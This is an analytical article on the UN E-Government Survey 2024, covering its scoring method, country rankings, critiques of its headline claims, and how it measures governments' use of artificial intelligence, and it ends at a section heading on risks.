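# The UN E-Government Survey 2024 and its treatment of artificial intelligence in the public sector

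## What the survey is and how it scores a country

The United Nations E-Government Survey ranks the world's governments every two years by what they offer online and how readily their people can use it. The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA), part of the UN Secretariat, compiles it. The United Nations' *What is e-government* defines e-government as the use of information and communication technology to deliver public services to citizens and businesses more effectively and efficiently. Filing a tax return on a website is one example. The term has widened to include open government data and most other online dealings between officials and the public. DESA uses "digital government" to mean the same thing.

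The survey goes back to 2001. In March of that year, DESA and the Italian government brought 122 countries together in Naples to discuss e-government, and in July the department published a first benchmarking report. UN DESA's *A Digital Government Model Framework for Sustainable Development*, the opening chapter of the 2024 edition, says the index was created because governments wanted to know where they stood, and a UN ranking would look neutral while a company's might not. The method took its present shape in 2003, as the average of three indices, and DESA has made small adjustments since. Its view of what the score measures has changed more. DESA called it "readiness" in 2004 and 2005, and "maturity" from 2008 until 2014, when it dropped that word because it suggested an end point.

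Digital ministries use the results to plan and to win domestic political support for their projects. Other rankings, including the World Bank's GovTech Maturity Index and the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights, use the scores as inputs. A quirk in DESA's method can therefore affect those rankings too, and their readers may not realize it.

The 2024 edition, published on 17 September 2024, is the thirteenth. It has four chapters and, for the first time, a short addendum on artificial intelligence (United Nations, 2024). Two chapters cover global and regional results, and a third reports scores for the website of the largest city in each country. The remaining chapter sets out a new Digital Government Model Framework, a planning scheme that takes a government from general principles, through practical needs such as digital identity and leadership, to strategies,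 metrics and development goals. The survey ranks all 193 UN member states. Xinhua's *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist* (2026) reports that a newer edition adds the State of Palestine and still scores countries on the same three dimensions.

### Reading the portals

DESA gathers its own evidence for the Online Services Index (OSI), which scores what a government's websites offer, by having volunteers go through the sites with a checklist. UN DESA's *E-Government Survey 2024 Technical Appendix* (2024) reports 261 volunteers from 127 countries, covering 67 languages. Each first had to complete two practice assessments. For each country, two volunteers who knew one of its official languages independently examined the national portal and main ministry sites as an ordinary user would. Features that such a user could not readily find did not count.

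The 2024 checklist had 183 items, three more than in 2022. Most earn 1 point if the feature is present and 0 if it is missing or inaccessible. Transactions earn 0 points if the site has nothing on the service, 1 if it explains the service but the user has to finish offline, and 2 if the user can do everything on the site, including paying and receiving the document.

When two volunteers' answers differed by less than 20%, they tried to resolve the differences themselves. If the gap was between 20% and 50%, both had to repeat the assessment. Above 50%, the system disqualified the assessment and a DESA reviewer took over. A senior reviewer then checked every file. These precautions are sensible, but the later rounds of quality control are harder to judge. DESA compared the results with past patterns, rechecked countries that had moved a lot, recalculated several times, and "fine-tuned" the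 questions to stabilise the data. Its account gives no example of a question that changed in this way. Checking outliers catches mistakes, but it may also pull a country back toward its previous position.

The checklist records whether a feature exists, but not how many people use a service or whether they find it good. UN DESA lists usage and usability among the things the index leaves out. It also acknowledges that a review of national portals may underrate federal countries, whose states run many services themselves. UN DESA's *Global Trends in E-Government* (2024), the survey's second chapter, gives restricted access to data and portals as one reason why Afghanistan, Yemen and four other countries fell into a lower group. UN DESA publishes toolkits that explain the criteria the volunteers use, which helps ministries that are just starting out as well as those that want to add features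 for the sake of the score.

UN DESA also sends every government the Member States Questionnaire to collect portal addresses and information on laws, strategies and the authority in charge of e-government. The answers do not earn points directly, but reviewers use them to check doubtful cases and fill gaps. In 2024, 110 member states (57%) replied, and 155 have replied since 2022. DESA says participation is falling. Most of the survey's figures on AI come from this questionnaire and are therefore self-reported by governments.

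### From points to an index

The checklist items fall into five groups, which DESA weights by each group's share of the questions in 2022. Services make up 45% of the OSI, e-participation 35%, institutional framework 10%, and content and technology 5% each. The e-participation items cover features such as online consultations, participatory budgeting and open data.

DESA cannot simply add up the points, because a group with many questions has a much wider spread of scores than a group with few. It first converts each country's total in a group into a z-score:

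z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the country's total, μ is the average across all countries, and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far countries typically lie from that average. Suppose the average country scores 60 on services, with a standard deviation of 20. A country with 80 gets a z-score of +1. If the average on technology is 6 and the standard deviation is 2, a country with 8 also gets +1. Both results now mean the same thing, one typical step above the average, and DESA can weight and add them:

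total = 0.45 × services + 0.35 × e-participation + 0.10 × institutional framework + 0.05 × content + 0.05 × technology

The version of this formula in the appendix has the content term twice. That must be a slip, since the stated weights already come to 100% with content in only once. The last step stretches the totals onto a scale from 0 to 1:

OSI = (country's total − lowest total) / (highest total − lowest total)

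DESA calculates the other two indices the same way, computing z-scores first and rescaling to 0–1 at the end, but it relies mostly on other agencies' statistics. The Telecommunications Infrastructure Index (TII) covers access to networks, and the Human Capital Index (HCI) covers education and, since 2024, what DESA calls e-government literacy.

| Index | Parts | Weight of each part | Source of the data |
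|---|---|---|---|
| TII | Internet users; mobile subscriptions; active mobile-broadband subscriptions; affordability | 1/4 | International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications |
| HCI | Adult literacy; enrolment from primary school to university; expected years of schooling; average years of schooling; e-government literacy | 1/5 | UNESCO for the first four, DESA's portal review for the last |

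DESA caps both kinds of mobile subscription at 120 per 100 inhabitants, so subscriptions above that level don't raise a country's score. Where the ITU has no current figure, DESA uses the most recent one it can find.

### The final average

The overall score, the E-Government Development Index (EGDI), is the plain average of the three:

EGDI = (OSI + TII + HCI) / 3

Denmark came first in 2024. UN DESA gave it 0.9992 for online services, 0.9966 for telecommunications and 0.9584 for human capital, which average to its overall score of 0.9847.

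Denmark ranked first overall without ranking first on any of the three indices. South Korea had the top score of 1.0000 for online services, the United Arab Emirates for telecommunications and Australia for human capital. On each index, the country with the highest total gets 1.0000, however many items it missed, and the country with the lowest gets 0.0000. The Central African Republic's 0.0000 on the telecommunications index (TII) therefore means that it had the lowest total, not that it has no telephones. A country's score can also fall without the country getting any worse, if the leader pulls further ahead. The United Nations' *E-Government Development Index (EGDI)*, a short guide from DESA, explains that the index rates governments relative to one another and does not measure e-government in an absolute sense.

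Because the overall score is an average, it can hide large differences between its components. In the country tables from UN DESA, Libya scores 0.0808 for online services (the OSI), close to the lowest in the world, and 0.9639 for telecommunications, about the same as Norway. Rwanda is nearly the reverse, with 0.8207 for online services and 0.3724 for telecommunications. Yet their overall scores are similar, at 0.5466 for Libya and 0.5799 for Rwanda, and both count as "high". The OSI is therefore a better guide than the overall score to whether a government has put its services online.

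"High" here is one of four bands:

- very high: 0.75 to 1.00
- high: 0.50 to just under 0.75
- middle: 0.25 to just under 0.50
- low: under 0.25

DESA splits each band into four rating classes. VH, the top class of the top band, held 18 countries in 2024. The cut-offs between bands are round numbers with no particular meaning, so countries with similar scores can fall in different bands. Liberia, at 0.2513, is in the middle band, and Burundi, at 0.2480, is in the low band.

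Standardising the three indices before averaging them does not make equal weights "genuinely represent" equal importance, although UN DESA gives this as its reason for doing so. Z-scores matter within each index, where DESA adds up parts with different scales. They have no effect at the final step, because DESA then rescales each index to 0–1 according to where a country lies between the lowest and the highest, and subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation does not change that position. The three indices can therefore enter the average with different spreads, and the one with the widest spread affects the ranking most.

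UN DESA's regional averages give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Europe leads Africa by 0.47 on telecommunications, 0.41 on human capital and 0.40 on online services. Telecommunications therefore accounts for about 37% of the overall gap, compared with 33% if the three components contributed equally. This distortion is small, and composite indices in general are prone to it. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) examined the UN's Human Development Index and found that holding adult literacy fixed would reduce the variation in scores by 77%, while holding income per head fixed would reduce it by 84%, even though income had one and a half times the weight of literacy.

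### What changed in 2024

Two of the three indices gained a new component. In the TII, affordability replaced the number of fixed-broadband subscriptions, because DESA was finding it increasingly hard to get reliable subscription data from member states. The new measure combines the prices of a fixed-broadband connection and of a mobile plan with at least 2 GB of data, 140 minutes of calls and 70 text messages, with each price taken as a share of national income per head. This looks like an improvement, because the ITU now has price data for every member state and a network is of little use to people who cannot afford it.

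The change to the HCI is more questionable. UN DESA added e-government literacy as a fifth part and gave all five parts equal weight, whereas the original four were weighted unequally in 2022. It warns that HCI values are no longer directly comparable with those of earlier years.

UN DESA uses "e-government literacy" to mean how well people in every part of society, and vulnerable people in particular, can make full use of online services. It computes this measure from features of government portals, without testing or surveying people. The features include a search function, user support, live chat with a person, a privacy policy, guidance on using the services, digital identity management and help with free internet access. A government could therefore raise its "human capital" score by adding a search box and a help page. A well-run adult education programme would change this part of the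 score only if it left some trace on the portal.

The e-government literacy measure would have some merit under another name, because clear guidance and a person to chat with lower the skill a user needs, and it is reasonable to give governments credit for them. But the OSI already exists to give that credit. With e-government literacy in the HCI, the portal review feeds two of the three indices, and its nominal share of the overall score rises from a third to 40% (1/3 + 1/5 × 1/3). The HCI's four measures of schooling and literacy together make up about 27% of the overall score.

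UN DESA partly acknowledges the problem by describing the new indicators as "more focused on the supply side", meaning on what governments provide. The same chapter points to a measure much closer to the name, indicator 4.4.1 of the Sustainable Development Goals, which is the share of young people and adults with information technology skills. DESA may have built a substitute from material it already had because the index needs data for all 193 countries.

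## The 2024 ranking and how it was received

Denmark came first in 2024 for the fourth edition in a row, followed by Estonia and Singapore. Xinhua reports that South Korea leads the 2026 edition, which DESA released on 19 November 2026, with Denmark second and Singapore still third. The table lists the 2024 top ten with their UN DESA scores and 2026 ranks.

| Rank 2024 | Country | Score 2022 | Score 2024 | Rank 2026 |
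|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denmark | 0.9717 | 0.9847 | 2 |
| 2 | Estonia | 0.9393 | 0.9727 | 8 |
| 3 | Singapore | 0.9133 | 0.9691 | 3 |
| 4 | South Korea | 0.9529 | 0.9679 | 1 |
| 5 | Iceland | 0.9410 | 0.9671 | 6 |
| 6 | Saudi Arabia | 0.8539 | 0.9602 | 4 |
| 7 | United Kingdom | 0.9138 | 0.9577 | 7 |
| 8 | Australia | 0.9405 | 0.9577 | 10 |
| 9 | Finland | 0.9533 | 0.9575 | 9 |
| 10 | Netherlands | 0.9384 | 0.9538 | outside the top ten |

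In 2024, Estonia ranked second with a score only 0.015 higher than that of Australia, which ranked eighth. Small differences decide places near the top, so Estonia's drop to eighth in 2026 does not necessarily mean that its services got worse.

### Large moves

Saudi Arabia's score rose by far the most among the top ten, from 0.8539 to 0.9602. Bahrain, which ranked 18th, rose even more, from 0.7707 to 0.9196.

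The United States slipped from 10th to 19th. A simple explanation is that other countries rose. The United Nations' *Denmark, Finland and South Korea top the 2022 UN e-government ranking* (2022) lists the United States between the Netherlands, which scored 0.9384, and the United Kingdom, which scored 0.9138, so its 2024 score of 0.9195 would have placed it tenth in 2022 too. Mitchell's *E-Government Development Index* (2024), an overview for the Internet Society, likewise says that the countries that lost the most places mostly did so because others overtook them. FedScoop's *UN report* (2024), an article in the American trade press, attributes the American fall partly to gaps in high-speed broadband coverage. That is doubtful, because no part of the telecommunications index measures coverage, and DESA had just dropped the index's fixed-broadband component.

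The United States also fell out of VH, the top rating class, by 0.0001, the gap between its score and Bahrain's. UN DESA describes the classes as quartiles, and a quarter of the 76 countries in the very high band is 19, which would have kept the United States in. The *Country Data* page on UN DESA's website lists it under VH, along with seven other countries that the survey leaves out of the class. Xinhua reports that the United States returned in 2026, when the class grew from 18 countries to 21, and that Ireland, Kazakhstan and Poland joined for the first time, although Ireland and Kazakhstan already have the VH label on the 2024 web page. A country's entering or leaving this class therefore means little.

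The very high band grew from 60 countries in 2022 to 76 in 2024. South Africa and Mauritius became the first African countries in it, with Mauritius scoring 0.7506, just above the 0.75 threshold. The low band also grew, from 7 countries to 11, which UN DESA attributes mainly to conflicts and their aftermath. *联合国调查：全球电子政务水平提升但地区差距明显* (尚, 2026), a Chinese-language report from Xinhua, gives 84 countries in the very high band and 10 in the low band for 2026.

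Madrid and Tallinn led the city ranking in 2024 with nearly 93% of the features on DESA's municipal checklist, according to *Launch of the United Nations E-Government Survey 2024* (Aquaro, 2024), the launch-day slides of DESA's head of digital government. UN DESA's *Executive Summary* (2024) reports that about 22% of the cities showed no sign of a working official website. By 2026, six cities shared first place, and the top group had grown from 42 cities to 68.

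### Regions and incomes

The regional averages in 2024 were 0.8493 for Europe, 0.6990 for Asia, 0.6701 for the Americas, 0.5289 for Oceania and 0.4247 for Africa. Asia's average had risen the most in two years, by 7.7%, and Europe's the least, by 2.3%. The order was the same in 2026, but Oceania and Africa gained the most, with rises of 15.5% and 10.5%.

The ranking closely follows national income. All 18 countries in the top class are high-income. Of the 105 countries above the world average, 57 are high-income, 31 upper-middle-income and 17 lower-middle-income; none is low-income. UN DESA attributes this to richer countries having more money for networks, online services and education. That is plausible, but those three things are also close to what the index measures.

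The average for low-income countries fell by 6.7%, from 0.2963 to 0.2764. UN DESA reads this as a deepening digital divide, but nearly all of the fall comes from a 15.6% drop in the group's human capital index, which UN DESA attributes mainly to its new way of measuring human capital. A 5.6% loss on online services and a 7.1% gain on telecommunications nearly offset each other. The loss on online services is better evidence of a widening gap, because the portal checklist hardly changed between the two editions and lower-middle-income countries gained 8.6% on it.

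### The rise in the world average

The United Nations' press release for the launch, *Denmark, Estonia and Singapore top the 2024 UN E-government ranking* (2024), contains two headline claims of progress. One is that the world average had risen. It went from 0.6102 to 0.6382, an increase of 4.6%, and the three indices contributed very unequally. Each makes up a third of the overall score, so its effect on the total is its own change divided by three.

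| Index | World average 2022 | World average 2024 | Change | Effect on the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online services (OSI) | 0.5554 | 0.5754 | +3.6% | +0.007 |
| Telecommunications (TII) | 0.5751 | 0.6896 | +19.9% | +0.038 |
| Human capital (HCI) | 0.7001 | 0.6494 | −7.2% | −0.017 |
| Overall (EGDI) | 0.6102 | 0.6382 | +4.6% | +0.028 |

The world average rose only because the telecommunications index did. Without that increase, it would have fallen by 0.010. Online services, the component that digital ministries control most directly, added only 0.007.

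UN DESA attributes the large fall in human capital to the new e-government literacy component and says the fall does not indicate disinvestment. It attributes the large rise in telecommunications to investment in infrastructure after the pandemic. But DESA changed both indices in 2024, so a new component could also have raised the telecommunications index.

The change to the TII probably raised scores. It replaced fixed-broadband subscriptions with affordability. Fixed broadband is scarce outside rich countries, so most countries were far behind the leaders on the old measure. Many middle-income countries have few fixed lines but fairly cheap mobile data, so the new measure puts them closer to the top. The results by income fit this explanation. Average TII scores rose by 33.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 24.5% in upper-middle-income ones, but by only 9.6% in high-income countries,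 which already had fixed lines, and 7.1% in low-income countries, where many people can afford neither kind of connection. However, a real spread of mobile internet through middle-income countries would produce a similar pattern. Recalculating the 2022 scores with the 2024 method would show how much of the rise is due to each.

Some of the increase must be real, because internet use grew from about 59% to about 68% of people, a large change between two editions of a survey. But the world average shows how far the typical country trails the leaders, and it cannot show how much digital government has improved overall. Because the scores are relative, a rise of five percentage points in internet use everywhere would leave the average unchanged. The average rises when the typical country gets closer to the leader, or when the country in last place falls further behind and everyone else scores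 better by comparison. Nearly everyone in the leading countries is already online, so much of the recent growth in internet use was probably other countries catching up, which does raise the average.

In 2026 the average rose by another 4.6%, to 0.6675, and the same doubt applies. According to EconoTimes' *South Korea Leads 2026 U.N. E-Government Survey After 12-Year Gap* (2026), the infrastructure index now also covers systems for digital identity checks and data exchange. Xinhua reports that the average for the least developed countries, a UN category of poor and vulnerable states, rose by 16% in two years. That gain is hard to interpret because the method changed in that period.

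UN DESA warns in the survey's technical appendix that updates to the method can affect comparisons between editions, and that a lower score or rank does not necessarily mean worse performance. The same caution applies to improvements in score or rank.

### The people "lagging" behind

The second claim is that the share of the world's population lagging in digital government development fell from 45.0% to 22.4%. DESA counts everyone in a country that scores below the world average as lagging, regardless of their own access. In 2024 that included everyone in Kenya, which scored 0.6314 overall, even though its online services score of 0.7770 was in the very high range. India did not score below the average, so none of its population was counted as lagging, including people who had never been online.

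With this definition, a populous country can greatly reduce the lagging share by rising above the global average EGDI. India and Bangladesh both did so between 2022 and 2024, even though the average itself rose from 0.6102 to 0.6382. India's score rose from 0.5883 to 0.6678, and Bangladesh's rose from 0.5630, UN DESA's figure for 2022, to 0.6570. India has about 1.44 billion people and Bangladesh about 170 million, together roughly 20% of the world's population, so the two countries account for nearly nine-tenths of the 22.6-percentage-point fall in the lagging share.

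UN DESA's executive summary singles out India and Bangladesh, while the press release mentions only advances in Asia and steady improvement in the Americas. Both countries made progress, but India rose only eight places, from 105th to 97th, and Bangladesh 11, from 111th to 100th. Both belong to the lower-middle-income group, whose telecommunications scores rose steeply in the year DESA changed the index, so the new method may have contributed to their progress.

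India could also drop back below the world average. Its 2024 score is only 0.0003 above the 2026 average of 0.6675. If its score had fallen by 0.001 between the 2024 and 2026 editions, the number of people counted as lagging would have risen by more than 1.4 billion, with almost no change in anyone's services.

DESA has also published conflicting totals for the number of people lagging. At the launch it gave 1.73 billion, or 22.4%, and FedScoop repeated both figures. Aquaro's slides for the press briefing that same day gave 23.7%. A later version of DESA's executive summary raises the number to 1.9 billion but leaves the share at 22.4%. With a world population of about 8 billion, 22.4% is 1.8 billion people, while 23.7% is 1.9 billion. The correct share is therefore almost certainly 23.7%. If so, India and Bangladesh account for more than nine-tenths of the fall since 2022.

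Xinhua reports that in the 2026 results, 1.95 billion people live in countries below the average, 53.3 million more than in 2024. That increase is consistent with the corrected 2024 figure of 1.9 billion, whereas the 1.73 billion that DESA first published would imply an increase of about 220 million. DESA evidently started from the corrected figure, so anyone who takes the 2024 number from the early press coverage will overstate the increase.

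An increase of 53.3 million people is about 2.8% over two years. Population growth could explain all of it, since around two-thirds of these people live in Africa, where the population grows by more than 2% a year. The African figures are especially hard to interpret because the threshold, the world average, changes between surveys. Africa's average score rose by 10.5% between 2024 and 2026, yet the share of Africans living below the world average also rose, from 84.4% in Aquaro's slides to about 87%.

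### Press, governments and critics

Journalists mostly repeated the headline figures. Biometric Update's *UN sees positive strides in digital government service delivery* (2024) reported that the proportion of people left behind had halved, and Mitchell called the fall the most significant change since 2022. FedScoop described the 1.73 billion as people "still needing access to basic digital services", which is not what DESA had counted. Hirdaramani (2024), in *Asia an emerging leader in digital government, says UN report*, made Asia's rise the main story. That was a safer choice because Asia did gain more than any other region, though the new telecommunications index also raised its average.

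Governments and the media close to them report a good rank as an achievement. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam climbs 15 places in UN e-Government Index* (2024) linked Vietnam's rise to heavy investment in digital public services. Radio Pakistan's *Pakistan climbs 17 places to rank 119th in UN E-Government Development Index* (2026) and Times of Oman's *Oman advances eight places to rank 33rd in UN e-Government Index 2026* (2026) put the number of places gained in the headline. Governments can also make use of a disappointing rank. a2i (2023), a Bangladeshi government programme for digital services, conceded that 111th place in 2022 might look like a let-down, but cited the survey as evidence of "tangible, measurable progress" over 15 years.

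EconoTimes reports that South Korea's interior ministry linked the country's first place in 2026 to efforts to make services easier to use, such as adjustable font sizes and tailored help for older people. That may be the wrong explanation, because South Korea's rank for online services fell from first to fourth. It rose from 17th to 11th on human capital and from sixth to fifth on telecommunications. The ministry may still be partly right if DESA counted such features towards e-government literacy, which it includes in human capital.

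Scholars' more basic objection is that the index measures what governments supply, not what people use. This matters most for countries whose governments build services with the ranking in mind.

UN DESA concedes much of this criticism in its technical appendix. Assessors have no page views or session data, so they must judge a portal by its visible features and content. DESA also notes that private companies provide many digital services in some countries, and that governments now also reach people through mobile apps, messaging and chatbots, which change faster than the checklist does. DESA consults usage statistics and outside evaluations where it can get them, but only as supplementary evidence.

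That answer is honest, but it does not resolve the objection. To do so, DESA would need comparable usage data from 193 governments, many of which do not return its questionnaire. Aquaro, quoted by FedScoop, advises focusing on the survey's policy recommendations and its new planning framework for a fuller picture of each country. The United Nations nevertheless named the three top-ranked countries in the title of its press release in both 2022 and 2024.

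Countries' order can change considerably depending on what a ranking measures. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has its own Digital Government Index, which covers matters such as how governments use data and how far they design services around users. Biometric Update's *South Korea, Australia, Portugal top OECD Digital Government Index for 2025* lists Denmark in eighth place. Portugal, third in the OECD's index, came 49th in the UN's 2024 ranking.

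## What the survey found about governments' use of AI

The 2024 survey measured governments' use of AI only indirectly. Volunteers checked whether national portals had an AI chatbot, governments reported their laws and strategies on the Member States Questionnaire, and UN DESA picked a few examples of AI in public services. UN DESA's *Addendum on AI and Digital Government* (2024) relies on the questionnaire and the examples. The chatbot figure is the closest of the three to a measure of actual use, and it hardly changed in two years.

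### Chatbots on government portals

In 2024, 27% of member states had a portal with an "AI-enabled chatbot", up from 26% in 2022, according to UN DESA. Those rounded percentages mean 50 or 51 countries in 2022 and 52 or 53 in 2024, so the net gain was three countries at most. One might have expected a much larger rise, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two editions. Other portal features did spread, and the share of portals updated within the past month, for example, rose from 83% to 89%.

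The figure is hard to interpret because a volunteer who sees a chat window can't easily tell whether a language model or a fixed script is producing the answers. If the volunteer had already counted a crude bot, replacing it with a much better one would not change the figure. The figure also leaves out any AI that officials use internally, such as a system that flags suspicious tax returns.

### Laws and strategies

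The questionnaire figures are larger, but they concern rules and plans. UN DESA pools the answers from 2022 and 2024.

| What governments reported | Yes | Answers | Share of answers | Share of all 193 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law on new or emerging technologies | 90 | 142 | 63% | 47% |
| A law on the ethical or responsible use of AI in public administration | 44 | 93 | 47% | 23% |
| A national e-government strategy that mentions AI | 94 | not given | – | 49% |
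| An e-government strategy of any kind | 121 | 137 | 88% | 63% |

The 63% figure is nearly useless as a measure of AI legislation because the question covers technologies "such as" AI, robotics, blockchain, 5G and the Internet of Things (everyday devices connected to the internet). A country that regulates 5G networks can truthfully answer yes without having an AI law.

The question on ethical AI is much more relevant, but the number of governments answering falls from 142 to 93, and UN DESA does not explain why. Governments without such a law may prefer to leave the question blank, in which case 47% overstates how common these laws are.

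The figures for e-government strategies give some idea of the likely error, because volunteers also looked for those strategies on the portals of all 193 countries. They found strategies for 81% of countries, according to UN DESA. That is below the questionnaire's 88%, which suggests that the governments that answer are somewhat more advanced than the rest. It is also well above 63%, so many governments that gave no answer do have a strategy. If the same pattern holds for the question on ethical AI, the true share of countries with such a law in 2024 was between 23% and 47%.

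The number of countries with strategies that mention AI rose from 65 in 2020 to 94, which UN DESA calls "solid progress". Part of the increase may come from pooling, because the later figure combines two editions of the survey instead of one, and a second round of forms can only add countries. Mentioning AI in a strategy is also easy. *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), which summarizes OECD work for the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform website, reports that governments are much better at developing digital strategies than at carrying them out or monitoring them.

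The survey's best figure on AI rules is in its chapter on global trends, and the addendum does not use it. Volunteers found a law, policy or strategy document on AI in 42% of countries, or about 82. The figure covers every member state and is based on documents the volunteers found, but it counts binding laws and statements of intent together.

### Who answered, and which region leads

UN DESA's technical appendix lists the governments that returned the 2024 questionnaire. The list has 110 entries, but Estonia, Eswatini and Ethiopia each appear twice, so it names only 107 countries, or 55% of UN members. The United States and France are missing. Iceland and the Netherlands, which both ranked in the survey's top ten, are also missing, and so is Togo, whose cash payments are one of the addendum's main examples of AI in government.

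Any of these countries could still be included in the pooled figures if it submitted a form in 2022. Nearly a third of the 155 countries in the pool last replied in that round, so their answers probably predate ChatGPT and the many AI rules that followed it.

The gaps matter most for the addendum's regional comparison. UN DESA reports that Asia ranks first on every question about AI governance, with Europe close behind, and that the Americas, Africa and Oceania average less than half the rates of those two. But the addendum's chart probably shows numbers of countries rather than rates, because its axis stops at 34 although the world figure for one of the questions is 63%. A region where many countries return their forms will therefore rank high whatever its laws are like.

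The next table shows how many forms each region returned in 2024, counted from the list in the appendix, and what the volunteers found on the portals.

| Region | Members | Returned the 2024 form | Had an AI law, policy or strategy document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 47 | 38 (81%) | 21 (45%) |
| Europe | 43 | 30 (70%) | 32 (74%) |
| Americas | 35 | 19 (54%) | 13 (37%) |
| Africa | 54 | 14 (26%) | 12 (22%) |
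| Oceania | 14 | 6 (43%) | 4 (29%) |

Countries in Asia returned the most questionnaires, Europe came fairly close, and the other regions each returned half as many as Asia or fewer. UN DESA describes almost exactly the same regional pattern for AI governance. The addendum therefore seems to have mostly measured which governments returned questionnaires, though the 2022 responses could change this somewhat. UN DESA singles out Oceania as needing substantial support because only two or three of its countries have AI rules or policies. If only about six of them answered, that proportion is not far from the world rate on the ethical-AI question.

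On the portals, Europe leads Asia by a wide margin, and the Americas are not far behind Asia. The last column of the table corrects an apparent mistake by UN DESA, which gives 59% for Europe, 39% for Asia, 24% for the Americas, 22% for Africa and 7% for Oceania. With the real number of countries in each region, those percentages add up to about 65 countries, or 34% of the world, but the same chart gives 42%. The total does match 42% if DESA divided every region's count by 54, the number of countries in Africa. The same correction works for the chart's figures on cloud computing, e-participation, misinformation and open data. Europe leads even on the uncorrected figures.

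### Examples from Togo, India and Singapore

Only the addendum's examples describe AI in use, and they are its weakest evidence because DESA chose them to illustrate the benefits. The addendum discusses risks such as biased data in general terms and gives no example of a government AI system that failed.

Novissi, a programme in Togo, sent people money by mobile phone during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to UN DESA, the programme used satellite images and household consumption data to identify the poorest villages, and then machine learning and phone data to prioritise among them. It paid out $22 million to 600,000 people "in urban areas" in three monthly instalments, or about $12 per payment.

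This account is contradictory, since an algorithm that ranks poor villages can't have chosen who received money in cities. The news story UN DESA cites for the payments is about a farmer. UN DESA has probably merged two parts of the programme, a large urban one and a rural one in which the algorithm helped to choose recipients. If so, much of the $22 million was distributed without AI.

The amount paid does not show that the algorithm worked. To judge that, one would need to know how many poor people it missed, and how many a simpler rule would have missed, such as paying everyone in the poorest districts. People without a phone are a particular worry because they leave no phone data for an algorithm to use. UN DESA describes the payments as effective but gives no figures on any of this.

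In Telangana, a state in southern India, a pilot called Saagu Baagu involved more than 7,000 chilli farmers. Their yields per acre rose by 21% and their selling prices by 8%, while they used 9% less pesticide and 5% less fertiliser. The higher yields and prices would mean about 31% more revenue per acre (1.21 × 1.08 = 1.31), a very large effect for a pilot.

UN DESA took these results from the World Economic Forum, which ran the project with the state government and so had an interest in its success. The addendum mentions no comparison with similar farmers outside the pilot, so good weather or a strong chilli market could account for part of the gain. The addendum does not explain what the AI did, either. If farmers also received ordinary advice or help selling their crop, that could have raised yields and prices without any AI.

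UN DESA gives no results for Singapore, reporting only that the government used AI in LifeSG, formerly Moments of Life, to streamline services including birth registration and elder care. Putting several services in one place is useful, but it does not require AI, and the addendum does not describe what AI added. It also does not describe what AI added to a "virtual doctor" self-assessment tool in Croatia or to traffic control in London, which it mentions in one line each.

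These cases show that governments on several continents had tried AI by 2024, but they are too few and too favourably chosen to show how common such projects were or how often they succeeded.

### How much AI counts in the ranking

AI has almost no effect on a country's rank. The chatbot is the only AI feature that UN DESA reports among the technical features of portals, and technology makes up 5% of the online services index, which is itself a third of the overall score. Countries' technology scores in the appendix all fall on sixteenths, such as 0.6875 and 0.7500, so that part of the checklist evidently has 16 points. If the chatbot earns one of them, its nominal weight in the overall score is:

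1/16 × 5% × 1/3 ≈ 0.10%

A chatbot may or may not earn a government a point in the survey's index. The list of assessed features published by UN DESA includes a sitemap, a help section and advanced search but no chatbot, though it also omits some features that the survey reports elsewhere. AI laws and strategies probably earn nothing. Scores for the institutional framework, the part of the index that covers laws and policies, are multiples of 1/25, which suggests 25 scored features, and the published list already has about that many without one on AI.

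Live chat with a human official counts for more than a chatbot because it is credited under e-government literacy, which makes up a fifth of the human capital index. E-government literacy scores are multiples of 1/18, so live chat has a nominal weight of 1/18 × 1/5 × 1/3, or about 0.37%, more than three times the maximum for a chatbot. A government that replaced its human helpdesk with an AI assistant could therefore lower its score, even if people got better answers. Whether that is a flaw depends on how good the assistant is, which the checklist doesn't measure.

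UN DESA's *Future of e-government assessment in the era of AI* (2023) summarises a session on the survey's methods that DESA held in March 2023, before the 2024 edition. Participants asked how to measure AI-based services, and how to account for services that governments spend heavily on but nobody uses. Some doubted that assessing only a country's portal could capture its AI development. DESA promised to keep updating the method with insights from the session, but the summary contains no proposal for measuring AI.

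The three questions DESA added to the checklist in 2024 were probably about ordinary services, because the number of online services assessed also rose by three, from 22 to 25. Leaving AI out can be defended, because a good service is just as useful to people with or without AI, and awarding points for AI would encourage governments to add it for show. But without AI in the scoring, the ranking isn't evidence of which governments lead in using it.

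### Government use of AI by 2026

According to Xinhua, the 2026 edition describes a shift towards AI-enabled and possibly "agentic" administration, in which AI systems could coordinate work between offices and anticipate what people need. Xinhua's report gives no figure for how many governments do this or use AI at all.

The OECD scores its members' central governments on "AI maturity", which is mainly how well prepared they are to use AI strategically and responsibly. *Adopting and governing AI in government*, part of the OECD's 2026 outlook on digital government, finds that this score has improved in most member countries. Because the score counts such things as national strategies for AI in government, it has some of the same limits as DESA's questionnaire. It also covers mostly rich countries.

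The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, published in September 2026, is a better source on actual use. The bank surveyed governments in 60 economies at all income levels, including their central digital agencies, ministries and the officials in charge of information systems. Most reported using AI in some form. These answers are also self-reported, but the bank asked about use and distinguished AI built into an organisation's work from AI that individual officials use when they choose.

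According to the World Bank, 44% of governments' internal use of AI is informal, with individual officials doing ad hoc tasks such as summarising a document or searching for information. In upper-middle-income and high-income economies, about a third of governments described their internal use as ad hoc. An official may save an hour by getting a summary from a chatbot, but the ministry has no common process to check and may not know that it happened. In low-income economies, 58% of governments named a lack of AI policies as an obstacle, while governments at every income level commonly cited poor or missing data.

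The bank's examples also include many uses of AI that a review of portals would miss. The Philippines uses AI to identify taxpayers who may be under-declaring their income, Thailand uses it to detect tuberculosis and lung cancer on chest X-rays, and the Democratic Republic of Congo uses it to help mark state examinations. Uganda has an assistant in the government's document system that answers staff questions about human resources. A volunteer reviewing Uganda's public websites would not find it, and Uganda did not return DESA's 2024 questionnaire.

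## What the survey advised on responsible AI, and how the advice has held up

The AI addendum to the 2024 survey advises governments to govern AI within their existing digital and data rules, combine regulation with investment in skills and infrastructure, and act together through the UN. These three recommendations have held up fairly well, partly because they are so general. The more specific advice, on human supervision and on supervised trials of new systems, has held up less well.

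### The risks

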